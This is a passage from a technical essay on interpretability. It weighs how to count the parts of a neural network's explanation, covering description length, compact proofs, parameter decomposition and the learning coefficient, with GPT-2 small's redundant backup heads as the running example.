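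The table compares these results with the description length of each set. The lengths assume, for illustration, 1,000 bits for a mechanism and 8 bits for each place it occurs, and omit the few bits needed to state the "or".

| Test | Sets that pass | Parts | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one part from the intact system changes the output | None | 0 | 0 bits |
| Faithfulness | {P}, {B} and {P, B} | 1 or 2 | 1,008 or 1,016 bits |
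| Minimality | {P}, {B} and {P, B} | 1 or 2 | 1,008 or 1,016 bits |
| Completeness | {P, B} | 2 | 1,016 bits |

The complete set has twice as many parts as the smallest faithful set, but its description is less than 1% longer. With $n$ copies instead of two, only the full set of $n$ is complete. If a set leaves out even one copy, removing all the copies in it disables the circuit but not the system, which can still use the omitted copy.

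Both columns describe the complete set correctly. People who count bits can accept the completeness test and agree that $B$ must appear in the explanation. They disagree only about how much length $B$ adds.

### Auditing and editing copies

A pointer such as "head 10.2 does what head 9.9 does" takes 8 bits to write down, but an auditor still has to check that it is true. Each head has 196,608 weights of its own, and any of them could make the statement false. Only half of the eight backup heads closely resemble name movers, so an auditor who checked one of those and assumed the other seven were the same would be wrong about four heads.

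Someone editing the network has a similar problem. An edit based on a list of only the three name movers would fail almost completely because the backups would take over, so the editor needs a list of all the copies. Even if a single instruction describes the change, the editor has to apply it to every copy and test the result.

People who prefer description length can fairly reply that redundant copies add to the work of using and checking an explanation without making it longer, just as a recipe doesn't get longer when a cook makes it eleven times. But one line of research measures how good an explanation is by the work needed to check it, which makes this reply harder to defend.

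### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turn explanations into mathematical proofs that a network reaches a certain accuracy. Running the network on every possible input always gives such a proof, and the exact accuracy, but takes a very long time. Someone who understands how the network works should be able to prove a good lower bound with much less computation. Gross and colleagues therefore measure an explanation by the length of the proof it allows (roughly, the number of arithmetic operations) and by how close the proven bound is to the true accuracy.

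The test used 151 small transformers that read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Running a model on all 16.8 million inputs takes about $2^{47}$ operations and shows an average accuracy of 99.9%. A proof that uses the model's division into attention and copying needs about $2^{25}$ operations and guarantees 95% accuracy. Proofs that rely on more detailed explanations need about $2^{21}$ operations, but the best guarantees only about 70%.

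The bounds get worse because a proof has to assume that every difference between the real network and the explained version does as much harm as possible. Small errors can then add up to a useless bound. If eleven heads each differ from the template by an error of size $e$, the worst-case total error is $11e$. Independent random errors would typically add up to only about $\sqrt{11}\,e \approx 3.3e$, but a proof can't assume independence without an argument for it. Gross and colleagues ran into the same problem within a single head. They could replace one product of matrices with a simple approximation with little error, but when they approximated each matrix separately, the worst-case error became orders of magnitude larger than the real one.

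All their models have one layer and one head, so their results don't show how fast proofs grow with the number of heads. Two follow-up studies show how fast proofs grow with the number of neurons.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained networks to combine permutations, such as the 120 ways to reorder five objects. For a network with $m$ neurons and a group of $|G|$ permutations, checking every pair of inputs takes time proportional to $m|G|^3$. Their proof labels each neuron with its role, builds an idealized network in which every neuron performs its role perfectly, and bounds the distance between it and the real network. This takes time proportional to $m|G|^2$, which is less by a factor of $|G|$ but still grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

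That factor includes copies. Wu and colleagues found that several neurons often fill the same role, with their contributions adding up to the right total. The idealized circuit needs only one neuron for each role, but the proof has to cover every neuron.

According to the explanation, all the neurons in a circuit share a certain vector. But in some of the 100 trained networks, the vector varied from neuron to neuron, and in others some of the required neurons were missing. Many of the networks for which the proof guaranteed nothing had one of these defects. Across the networks with neither defect, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

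The contrast between a short statement and many parts is sharpest in Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), *Modular addition without black-boxes*. They studied a network that adds two numbers $a$ and $b$ and gives the remainder after division by 59. Its 512 neurons fall into groups, one for each of four frequencies $k$. For each possible answer $c$, the neurons in a group together approximate an integral:

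$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b) + \phi\right)\right] \cos(kc + 2\phi)\, d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3} \cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve, at its own value of $\phi$, so the neurons share a pattern but are not exact copies.

One formula and four frequencies summarize what all 512 neurons do. Adding neurons would make the summary more accurate, because more rectangles approximate an integral better, but it would also make a component count grow without limit. The proof still has to include the position and width of every rectangle, though. Yip and colleagues aimed for a proof whose length is proportional to the number of parameters, which they describe as the information-theoretic limit. A proof that left out a neuron couldn't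 rule out that this neuron ruins the answer. Their proof guarantees that the error is at most 48% to 70% of the integral's typical size, depending on the frequency, while the actual error is 3% to 5%.

Nobody should expect such a proof for the name movers soon. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a way to construct proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations of many layers with one shared list of features. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the error bound after layer $l$, the method gives

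$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\, \varepsilon_{l-1} + \text{(new error at layer } l),$$

where $K_l$ is the most that layer $l$ can magnify a difference in its input. If every layer could double an error, twelve layers would multiply the first one by 4,096. For whole language models the resulting bounds are still too loose to guarantee anything, although they are informative for single MLP layers.

This research gives the best quantitative support for counting every component, but it measures the work of checking an explanation. In both follow-up studies, the description of how the network works stays short, and the length comes from confirming that the network matches it. A computer can easily read the few hundred thousand extra weights this involves. The checking counts toward the explanation's length only if an explanation has to include the evidence for it.

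### Many circuits for one behavior

Counting components is only useful if it is clear which ones to count. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tests this on a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is TRUE when exactly one of its two inputs is TRUE. The researchers enumerated its circuits and found 85 that reproduce its behavior perfectly. They also took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that could be carrying them out. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

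If a network with six hidden neurons has 85 perfect circuits, "the number of parts in the explanation" may have no definite value. One could count only the parts of the smallest circuit, but that would leave out the redundant copies, because the smallest faithful circuit in the "P or B" system has only one part.

The test behind the figure of 85 is a version of faithfulness, since it compares only the outputs of the circuit and the network. Completeness is stricter and would probably exclude many of the 85. It leaves exactly one set in "P or B", but in other cases more than one set can pass all three tests. For example, a model's score might be the sum of three parts, where $a$ and $b$ each add 1 and $c$ subtracts 1. The circuit $\{a\}$ is faithful, because $b$ and $c$ cancel and the full model also scores 1. It is also minimal, and it is complete because without $a$ both the circuit and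 the model score 0. The circuit $\{a, b, c\}$ passes all three tests as well, since removing any part changes the score by 1. The same model therefore has an explanation with one part and another with three. Such an arrangement is plausible in a real network, since GPT-2 small has heads that raise the right name's logit and heads that lower it.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* considers whether explanations need to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network could accept any circuit that works. The component count then describes the chosen circuit and shouldn't be quoted as a property of the network. Someone who wants to remove the behavior can't accept just any working circuit, because editing it may leave redundant copies intact. For that purpose, it makes sense to count every part that could carry the behavior under any of the edits being considered.

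### Few entities and short statements

Philosophers of science have long distinguished several kinds of simplicity, and *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies three of them to neural networks. Parsimony is the number of entities an explanation posits, conciseness is its description length, and complexity is its Kolmogorov complexity. Lower is better for all three, but they can rank explanations differently. For example, an explanation that posits eleven identical name movers scores badly on parsimony but well on the other two.

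Ayonrinde and Jaburi have doubts about parsimony because it is often unclear what counts as an entity, and because a plain count of entities treats a very complicated object and a very simple one alike. They cite sparse autoencoders, which researchers usually judge partly by how few features they use on each input, a form of parsimony. Judging them by description length instead avoided needless splitting of features and gave a principled way to choose the number of features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also criticize circuit research for treating each task separately and giving no credit when two tasks share parts.

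The complaint about entities is serious for transformers, because the architecture sets the boundaries between parts. The eleven name-copying heads in GPT-2 small sit in three layers, with four in layer 9, five in layer 10 and two in layer 11, so they count as three parts by layer or eleven by head. The whole 26-head circuit spans 11 of the model's 12 attention layers, so it hardly looks like a small subset when counted by layer. The choice of code can change the length of the shortest description by at most a constant, but component counts have no such limit, because splitting a head into smaller ones always raises the count.

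Defenders of component counting can argue that splitting a mechanism between two heads changes the effects of interventions, which mechanistic explanations are supposed to predict correctly. If one head writes 30% of the original output and another writes 70%, deleting the first leaves most of the behavior in place.

This answer works only if the units of intervention are fixed first. An editor could also scale down the original, undivided head by 30% and get the same result as deleting the smaller head of the pair. So the choice of units has to come from the task. Heads are reasonable units for a person who switches heads off, and single weights are the right units for a proof that has to account for each weight. Once the unit is stated, two people can count the same circuit and get the same number, but they can't compare it with a count in other units or with a count from a model whose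 designers divided the same computation among more heads.

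## The case for counting only what each input uses

Heads and layers are units that a network's designers chose, and training can spread one mechanism over several heads or fit several mechanisms into a single head. Parameter decomposition is a family of methods that look for units in the weights themselves, without assuming that these units follow the architecture. For each input, these methods list only the parts that the network needs, rather than everything that could produce the behavior, so they leave out any backup that the network can do without on that input.

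### Splitting the weights

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) write all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers, then look for several lists of the same length that add up to it. For example, a network with only three weights, 3, 5 and 2, could be the sum of a part with weights 3, 1 and 0 and a part with weights 0, 4 and 2. The middle weight belongs to both parts, which is how one weight can serve two mechanisms.

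A list like this can be split in endless ways, so Braun and colleagues impose three requirements. The parts must add up to the original weights. As few of them as possible should be needed for any given input. Each part must also be simple, because otherwise the whole network could count as a single part, which would explain nothing. They measure simplicity by rank. A rank-one matrix responds to one direction in its input and produces output along one direction, and a matrix of rank $r$ combines $r$ such operations.

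In their example, a network stores the fact that the sky is blue using weights scattered over several layers. If the split is right, one part holds everything these weights contribute to storing that fact. Subtracting that part should change the output on inputs where the network uses the fact and leave it unchanged on all other inputs.

It isn't obvious why the method should minimize the number of parts per input rather than the total. Filan (2025) asked Lee Sharkey, one of the method's developers, about this in the podcast episode *41 - Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*. Sharkey replied that the total matters too, and that training on many inputs should favor parts that several inputs share. But the total isn't enough in an example they discussed, a network that is really two separate networks, each handling half of the data. If this network is split into six parts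 that follow the boundary between the two networks, every input needs three of them. If the parts don't follow the boundary, every input needs all six. The total is six either way, so only the count per input favors the split that follows the boundary.

The first version of the method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), appeared in January 2025. It used gradients to estimate how much each part affected the output, and kept a preset number of the most influential parts. Each part took as much memory as the whole network, and Braun and colleagues tested the method only on toy models. A few months later, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, which take far less memory, and replaced the gradient estimate with an ablation test. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced Adversarial Parameter Decomposition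 (VPD), which makes this test stricter, and applied it to a small four-layer language model.

### Causal importance and masks

VPD gives every rank-one piece a causal importance at every token position. This is a number $g$ between 0 and 1 that shows how much of the piece one can remove there without changing the model's output, from any amount at 0 to none at 1. Measuring $g$ directly for every piece on every input would take too long, so a second neural network learns to predict it from the model's activations.

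To check the predictions, VPD multiplies each piece by a mask,

$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r,$$

where $r$ can be anything from 0 to 1. If $g = 0$, the mask can take any value from 0, which removes the piece, to 1, which leaves it intact. If $g = 1$, the mask is always 1. If $g = 0.3$, the mask can't fall below 0.3. Training then balances two aims. The masked model has to predict nearly the same next-token probabilities as the original, but every importance above zero adds a penalty. A piece therefore keeps a high importance only if the predictions get worse without it.

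Because the masks allow every mixture of removals, VPD requires any set of pieces that contains all the important ones to reproduce the output, whichever unimportant ones it also contains. Bushnaq and colleagues explain why the easier test, removing all the unimportant pieces at once, isn't enough. Suppose piece A pushes the output up and piece B pushes it down by the same amount. Removing both changes nothing, so the easier test could treat both as unimportant. Removing only one does change the output, so under VPD's rule both are important.

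They also describe a fake decomposition that would pass the easier test. It has one part for each input, a small set of made-up weights that gives the right output on that input alone and is declared the only important part there. One further part, which is never important, makes the parts sum to the model's weights. Each input then has a one-part explanation, but the collection is a lookup table that reveals nothing about how the model works. VPD's rule excludes this decomposition, because adding the made-up weights for other inputs would ruin the output.

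The rule also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of pieces reproduces the output on one sentence, and a different set does so on another, the two sets together should reproduce it on both. This matters for counting per input because otherwise a researcher could have a short explanation of every sentence and still be unable to combine them into an account of the model.

Nobody can check infinitely many masks, so the 2025 method tried random ones. VPD also searches for the most harmful masks it can find. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition without this search, they could later find masks that made its predictions worse than random. Even when a decomposition was trained with the search, a longer search still found ways to wreck the output by removing supposedly unimportant pieces. A causal importance of 0 is therefore a somewhat fragile estimate.

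### Applying the rule to copies

Bushnaq and colleagues don't work through the case of backup heads. The analysis below is an inference from their definitions and uses invented numbers.

If two copies each supply half of an output that the model needs, removing either one leaves only half of that output. Both copies have a causal importance of 1, so both count, no matter how similar they are.

The result changes if either copy is enough, as in the earlier system whose output is "P or B". Marking neither copy as important fails, because the masks could then remove both. Marking either one alone works, because every set that contains it gives the right output. Marking both would also satisfy the rule, but would double the penalty. So only one copy counts, and the rule does not determine which. With ten interchangeable copies, there would be ten equally good explanations, each marking a different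 copy.

Wang and colleagues' completeness test, by contrast, required both P and B, because it removes parts of the circuit itself. VPD's masks remove only what lies outside the important set. Once P counts as important, no mask can remove it, so the explanation never has to cover what B does when P is missing.

VPD's rule can be stricter than the completeness test when parts cancel. In the earlier example, where $a$ and $b$ each add 1 to a score and $c$ subtracts 1, the completeness test accepted both $\{a\}$ and $\{a, b, c\}$. VPD's rule accepts only $\{a, b, c\}$, because $a$ and $b$ without $c$ would score 2 instead of 1. The rule would probably also count the negative name movers in GPT-2 small on IOI sentences, because removing them should raise the logits of names.

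When the rule leaves the choice between copies open, VPD's penalties may determine it in ways that have little to do with the network. The main penalty is the sum of $g^p$ over all pieces, where $g$ is a piece's importance and $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. Suppose that half of P and half of B together give the full output. Using one copy alone, with an importance of 1, has a penalty of 1 throughout training. Using both, with importances of 0.5, has a penalty of $2 \times 0.5^2 = 0.5$ at the start and $2 \times 0.5^{0.4} \approx 1.52$ at the end. The penalty therefore favors dividing the importance between the copies early in training and choosing one copy later.

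VPD also has a smaller penalty on how often a piece is important, meant to break up pieces that combine two unrelated jobs. For a piece that is important $f$ times, the penalty is proportional to $f \log_2(1 + f)$, which grows slightly faster than $f$. If P is important 1,000 times and B never, this comes to about 9,967. If each is important 500 times, the total is about 8,969. The penalty therefore favors having the copies take turns, provided the importance network can find some feature of the inputs to divide them between the copies. Each input would still need one copy, but a list for the whole dataset would contain both.

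Backups seldom restore a behavior completely, so the count depends on how much error is allowed. Suppose P and B together give the full score, P alone gives 98% of it, and B alone gives 95%. GPT-2 small kept roughly 95% of its score after Wang and colleagues removed its name movers.

| Error allowed | Smallest important set | Copies that count |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | P and B | 2 |
| 3% | P | 1 |
| 10% | P or B, whichever one picks | 1 |

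VPD weighs the error in the predicted probabilities against the penalties, so its tolerance depends on the weights of those terms rather than on a fixed limit of this kind. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a later version could predict, for each piece, how accurate a description has to be before it includes that piece. Short descriptions would contain only the most influential pieces, and longer ones would add the rest. A backup would then enter at some level of accuracy, which seems more informative than deciding only whether it counts.

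### Copies within a layer

Exact copies in the same layer may add nothing to the explanation's length. VPD splits weight matrices that cover every head in a layer, so a single piece can span several heads. Pieces in attention layers usually do so in the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied. In GPT-2 small, one head's value matrix has 64 rows and a rank of at most 64. Stacking an identical matrix underneath gives 128 rows but leaves the rank unchanged, so the same 64 pieces can cover both heads. This holds even if the copy uses a different internal basis, because its rows still combine the same 64 directions. The same reasoning applies to the query, key and output matrices.

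Training should favor this shared version. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* points out that splitting one necessary piece into two raises the penalty, because both pieces are then necessary. With the shared version, dividing one head's output between two heads in the same layer, as in the earlier 30% and 70% example, would not raise the penalty.

Copies in different layers need separate pieces because they sit in different matrices. The eleven name-copying heads of GPT-2 small occupy three layers. If they were exact copies and all were necessary, they would need three heads' worth of pieces instead of eleven.

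### The cost of a group

A mechanism will often need several rank-one pieces, perhaps in different layers. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore sort the pieces into groups, and choose the grouping that makes this cost as low as possible:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i \left( \log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i \right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of groups, and $s_i$ is the number of token positions where group $i$ is important, meaning at least one of its pieces has an importance above 0.01. $r_i$ is the group's rank summed over all the matrices it spans, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of rank in the total.

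The two terms in the brackets correspond to two imagined receivers. One wants explanations for a whole dataset and receives a dictionary of all the groups once. After that, naming a group each time it is important takes $\log_2 k$ bits. The other wants an explanation of a single input and has no dictionary, so this person needs the actual numbers in every important group, and how many there are grows with the rank.

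Braun and colleagues derived an earlier version of the cost from the same idea. Two rank-one parts that the network always uses together need two labels if they are separate, but only one if they are merged. At $\alpha = 0$ only labels matter, so the method returns the whole network as one part. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, every part shrinks to rank one.

Take $k = 1{,}024$, so that a label costs 10 bits, and $\alpha = 1$. A rank-one mechanism that is important at 1,000 positions costs

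$$1{,}000 \times (10 + 1) = 11{,}000.$$

If an exact copy is important at the same positions and has its own group, the total rises to about 22,000. Merging the two groups gives $1{,}000 \times (10 + 2) = 12{,}000$. A copy that VPD never marks as important has $s = 0$, so it adds nothing directly. It only raises the number of groups to 1,025, which lengthens each label by 0.0014 bits and adds about 1.4 bits to the mechanism's 11,000.

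A merged copy looks cheap in this example because $\alpha$ is small. With larger values the same copy costs much more:

| $\alpha$ | One mechanism | Copy in its own group | Copy merged | Increase from merged copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,000 | 22,000 | 12,000 | 9% |
| 10 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 30,000 | 50% |
| 100 | 110,000 | 220,000 | 210,000 | 91% |

The same formula can therefore count an active copy almost once or almost twice. Bushnaq and colleagues say they did not tune $\alpha$ very carefully, since most of their pieces were interpretable without grouping.

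### What merging does not recognize

A merger can reduce the total because it uses one label instead of two at positions where both pieces are important. The formula simply adds their ranks, so it makes no difference whether the pieces resemble each other. Merging with a completely unrelated rank-one mechanism that is important at the same 1,000 positions would also bring the total to 12,000. At $\alpha = 1$, merging two equally common pieces reduces the total even if each is important on just over a sixth of the occasions when the other is.

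Filan raised a similar worry, using a car as an example. The steering wheel and the speedometer both matter whenever the car is moving, so the method might treat them as one mechanism. Sharkey answered that it depends on which function one wants to explain, because a driver who ignores the speed can do without a speedometer. They agreed that one needs varied inputs to tell mechanisms apart. The brakes are easier to distinguish, because the car behaves the same without them whenever the driver isn't braking.

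Some mechanisms may have no such moments. In a reply in the comments on *linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, the research team concedes that VPD would have trouble separating circuits in one layer if the model uses all of them at every position, or always uses them together. If two copies behave like this, it may be impossible to tell from the resulting group that it contains two.

By contrast, the formula gives no reason to merge exact copies that are important at different positions, and it doesn't reduce the count for their shared content. It can also miss connections within one mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues note that it relies on pieces being important at the same position, which may never happen for the query and key pieces of an induction head. This wouldn't separate the name movers from their backups, which all act at the last word of an IOI sentence. But it would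 tend to separate the S-inhibition heads from the duplicate token heads, which act earlier in the sentence.

The count also leaves out the dictionary. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the receiver gets it only once, so its length becomes negligible when the dataset is large enough. That is a sensible reason to ignore the dictionary when comparing groupings, but it is where an idle copy would add length. A rank-one piece of a 768 × 768 matrix has 1,536 numbers, or 12,288 bits at 8 bits each. This is more than the mechanism's total count over 1,000 positions, though only about 0.1% of its total over a million.

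Writing out an idle copy in full would add another 12,288 bits to a dictionary. The dictionary could instead use a 10-bit pointer to the original entry and a few more bits for the copy's location. VPD doesn't rule out such a dictionary, so one could count a copied mechanism once and still list only what each input uses. The published formula, however, adds almost nothing for an idle copy and the full rank of an active one, even if the active copy contains nothing new.

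### Doubts about what to measure

Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure that this is the right length to minimize. They want a short description of the computation that turns an input into an output, including its nonlinear steps. VPD instead shortens the description of the parameters involved, which they call a proxy for this. They see no reason to think rank and the frequency penalty are the best measures of simplicity, and they consider finding a general measure an open problem.

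The two descriptions can differ for backup heads. If *Copy Suppression* is right, the name movers suppress the backups on every ordinary IOI sentence. This suppression is part of the computation, so a full description would presumably mention it. But if the model can do without the backups on that sentence, a list of necessary parameters can omit both the backups and whatever suppresses them.

Even an agreed measure might not give a single answer. Sharkey told Filan that one has to fix how much error to allow and how simple the parts must be before asking how few parts are enough. Sharkey expected that the best one could get might be a range of trade-offs between error, the simplicity of the parts, and their number.

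The parts may not be unique either. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different random starting points, the average similarity between a rank-one piece and its closest match in another run was 0.28, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Before training it was 0.01, so the runs have something in common, but not much. They suspect that there may be a whole space of equally good decompositions. Two runs could then give the same number of pieces for a sentence but different pieces, even when no copies are involved.

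Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that the weights alone don't determine which parts are mechanisms, and tie each piece to a feature in the model's activations. They compared their pieces with VPD's on one weight matrix of Google's language model Gemma-2-2B. They showed another language model four text examples that activated one piece and one that activated a different piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It succeeded 62% of the time with their pieces and 20% with VPD's, which is no better than guessing.

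Cao and colleagues' method scales better than VPD, but it changes what "use" means. It drops VPD's ablation tests, which had mixed or negative effects in their experiments, and trains the active pieces to reproduce the weight matrix's output. A redundant copy writes to that output whether or not later layers depend on it, so the method would tend to count a copy that VPD could leave out. Counting what an input uses therefore requires deciding whether a part must be necessary to count as used, or only active.

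### Why leave idle circuits out

Taken literally, VPD's rule might make explanations very long. In theory, a network can contain more circuits than neurons, with every idle circuit adding a little noise. The noise is harmless as long as it mostly cancels out. If 100 idle circuits each add 1 or −1 at random, the total is typically about 10 away from zero. But a search for harmful masks could remove all the negative contributions and keep the positive ones, leaving a total of about 50. If that changes the output, the idle circuits can't be removed freely, and many of them would have to count as important.

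Bushnaq and colleagues don't want to count idle circuits. When they evaluate a decomposition, they make the search use the same masks for a whole batch of inputs, so that it can find systematic faults but can't fit the noise on a single sentence. They admit that idle circuits are somewhat involved in the output, and that a description without them is only mostly faithful to the mechanism. But the omission matters only in extremely rare cases, when someone removes a very particular set of pieces on a very particular input. Leaving idle circuits out makes the description drastically shorter while keeping nearly all of its predictive power.

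This trade is reasonable for someone who wants to predict or edit a model, though it isn't possible in a compact proof, which has to hold in the worst case. To test how far to take it in practice, Bushnaq and colleagues propose considering the ablations that people might realistically perform. For example, someone might remove the pieces that a model needs only for biology and want it to behave as before on everything else. A removal chosen for that purpose is very unlikely to match the noise on some unrelated sentence.

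The same test gives much less support for leaving out backup heads, because removing the name movers is an ablation that people do perform.

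## The case for measuring how tightly the parameters are fixed

The three ways of counting so far all require dividing the network into parts first, and different divisions give different answers. The learning coefficient, which comes from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, does not require such a division. It is low when many settings near the trained weights work equally well. A spare copy can allow the original's weights to change more without hurting performance, so redundancy may make a network simpler by this measure.

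### The learning coefficient

Training minimizes the loss, which for a language model is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next token. Take a small region around the trained weights, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of settings in it whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the trained network's. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, count the bits needed to single out these good settings. If they fill 1/1,024 of the region, that takes 10 bits. For small $\epsilon$, the volume follows the law

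$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda} \left(\log \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1},$$

where $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. It is roughly the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small. The multiplicity $m$ is a whole number, usually 1. It is higher where several sets of good settings cross, because there is extra room around the crossing.

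If each of a model's $d$ parameters matters independently, $\lambda$ is $d/2$. Neural networks have lower values because different weights can compute the same function. For example, one GPT-2 small head could contribute at most 98,304 (half its number of weights), but the free choice of internal basis described earlier lowers that maximum to 94,208. This figure doesn't depend on choosing a standard basis, because smooth, reversible changes of variables leave $\lambda$ the same, as Lau and colleagues prove.

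### The free energy formula

Watanabe's central theorem, which Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety*, shows how $\lambda$ enters into learning from data:

$$F_n = nL + \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n + \text{a bounded remainder}$$

The free energy $F_n$ is minus the logarithm of the average probability that the model gives to the data, where the average is over all parameter settings, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand. A lower value is better. $n$ is the number of training examples, and $L$ is the average loss of the best settings on them. The logarithms are natural, so $F_n$ is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

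The first term measures prediction error, and the next two measure complexity. The complexity terms come from the volume law. With $n$ examples, we can distinguish settings only if their losses differ by about $1/n$, and substituting $\epsilon = 1/n$ into $-\log V(\epsilon)$ gives both terms. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) describes the theorem as a generalization of the Laplace approximation, an older method that treats the best setting as the bottom of a single bowl.

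### Three cases with two parameters

The following illustrative cases have just two parameters, $a$ and $b$. The first and third are shifted versions of examples in Lau and colleagues and in Levine. The last row of the table leaves out $b$ for comparison. "Good settings" gives the share of a square where the loss is below one millionth. The square extends one unit in each direction from a perfect setting (for the third case, from the point where both parameters are 1).

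| What has to be right | Loss | $\lambda$ | $m$ | Good settings | Complexity at $n$ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parameters | $(a-1)^2 + (b-1)^2$ | 1 | 1 | 0.00008% | 13.8 nats |
| Only their sum | $(a+b-1)^2$ | 1/2 | 1 | 0.1% | 6.9 nats |
| Either one | $(a-1)^2(b-1)^2$ | 1/2 | 2 | 0.8% | 4.3 nats |
| $a$, with no $b$ | $(a-1)^2$ | 1/2 | 1 | 0.1% | 6.9 nats |

The good settings form a tiny disc in the first case and a strip in the second, where any increase in $a$ can be offset by a decrease in $b$. The second parameter therefore adds nothing to the complexity. Two heads that each write part of one output are similar, but they are more constrained than single numbers because the second head also has to attend to the right place.

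The third case is the closest to a backup. If either $a$ or $b$ is exactly 1, the other can be anything, so the perfect settings form two lines that cross where both are 1. Far from the crossing, only one parameter matters, so $m$ is 1 and the description length is the same as for a single parameter. At the crossing, $m$ is 2, and the spare copy reduces the description length by $\log\log n$, or 2.6 nats.

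This saving arises because the errors multiply. If $a$ and $b$ are both off by 0.03, the loss is $0.03^4$, which is less than one millionth. A single parameter would have to be within 0.001 of its correct value to achieve a loss that low. Real copies may not combine like this. If a network used whichever copy was more accurate, the good settings would form two strips, each as wide as the strip for a single copy, and the second copy would save only one bit, or 0.7 nats, however large $n$ became.

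Even the larger saving, 2.6 nats, is only 0.0000026 nats per example when spread over a million examples. If the spare copy worsens the average prediction by more than that, it is no longer an advantage.

The formula also becomes unreliable when there are many copies. With eleven parameters, any of which is enough, $\lambda$ is still 1/2 but $m$ is 11, and the formula gives a complexity of −19 nats at a million examples, although complexity can't be negative. The formula holds only as $n$ grows without limit, and a million examples is far too few for eleven copies. Calculating the volume directly shows that 91% of the settings around the crossing are good, so the true complexity is about 0.1 nats, which is still lower than for two copies.

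### Longer programs that are simpler

In *Simple versus Short* (2024), Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, argues for a similar conclusion about computer programs. Murfet considers a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads a program from a tape. The machine has a small chance $\epsilon$ of misreading each symbol. Varying these chances turns the discrete programs into points in a continuous space, where one can define $\lambda$.

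Suppose a single misreading of a symbol makes the output wrong. The chance of a wrong output is then proportional to $\epsilon$ and the loss to $\epsilon^2$, so the symbol adds 1/2 to the program's complexity, as an ordinary parameter does. If the output stays correct after any $s$ misreadings of that symbol, the loss rises more slowly, and Murfet shows that the symbol adds at most $1/(s+2)$. A program that corrects errors can therefore be simpler than an equally long and equally accurate program that doesn't.

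A later paper gives a tighter limit. Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, show that if a program has $d$ possible errors and can correct any $C$ of them, then

$$\lambda \le \frac{d}{2(C+1)}.$$

For a single symbol that can be misread once without spoiling the output, this gives 1/4 instead of 1/3. Spoiling the output takes two misreadings, which occur with probability proportional to $\epsilon^2$, so the loss is proportional to $\epsilon^4$.

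Murfet's comparison is between programs of equal length, but the same reasoning shows that a longer program can be simpler. Take an invented program of 100 symbols, each with one possible misreading, all of which matter independently. Its $\lambda$ is 50. Now add 20 symbols that make the machine run the program three times and accept the majority answer. One misreading can spoil only one of the three runs, so the original symbols now cost at most 1/4 each. The new symbols have no such protection and may cost 1/2 each. The total is at most

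$$100 \times \tfrac{1}{4} + 20 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 35.$$

The program is 20% longer and takes about three times as long to run, but its learning coefficient is at least 30% lower. A description-length count would rise by 20 symbols.

Adding error correction doesn't always help. Murfet and Troiani point out that the correcting mechanism can itself fail, and that whether $\lambda$ falls depends on which errors are possible. With 60 extra symbols instead of 20, the limit in this example would be 55, which would not guarantee a simpler program.

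### Backup heads as error correction

Murfet suggests that backup heads are a good candidate for this kind of error correction in neural networks, but says no one knows whether training favors it. The suggestion is attractive because it would make backups part of what keeps a network simple, but ablation evidence does not show that backups lower $\lambda$.

Self-repair is incomplete, which is part of the difficulty. Suppose that changing a name mover's weight by a small amount $\delta$ would change the output by $\delta$, and that the backups cancel 95% of this. The loss falls from $\delta^2$ to $(0.05\,\delta)^2$, so the acceptable range for the weight is 20 times wider, which saves $\log 20$, or about 3 nats. But the loss still grows with the square of $\delta$, so $\lambda$ is still 1/2. Only the constant in the volume law has changed, and the saving doesn't grow with more data. To lower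 $\lambda$, the backups would have to cancel small errors completely, at least to first order.

Ablation is also a large change, whereas $\lambda$ describes the effect of very small changes to the weights. A backup that responds only when a name mover is removed would not correct its small errors. Someone could test this by changing the name movers' weights slightly and measuring how much of the effect later heads undo.

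The backup's own weights may also lengthen the explanation. If a head is idle on indirect object sentences but does other work on the rest of the training text, that work restricts its weights. Lau and colleagues stress that $\lambda$ depends on the data distribution, so the same head could add almost nothing to $\lambda$ measured on one kind of sentence and a great deal on all text.

### Testing the measure by compressing models

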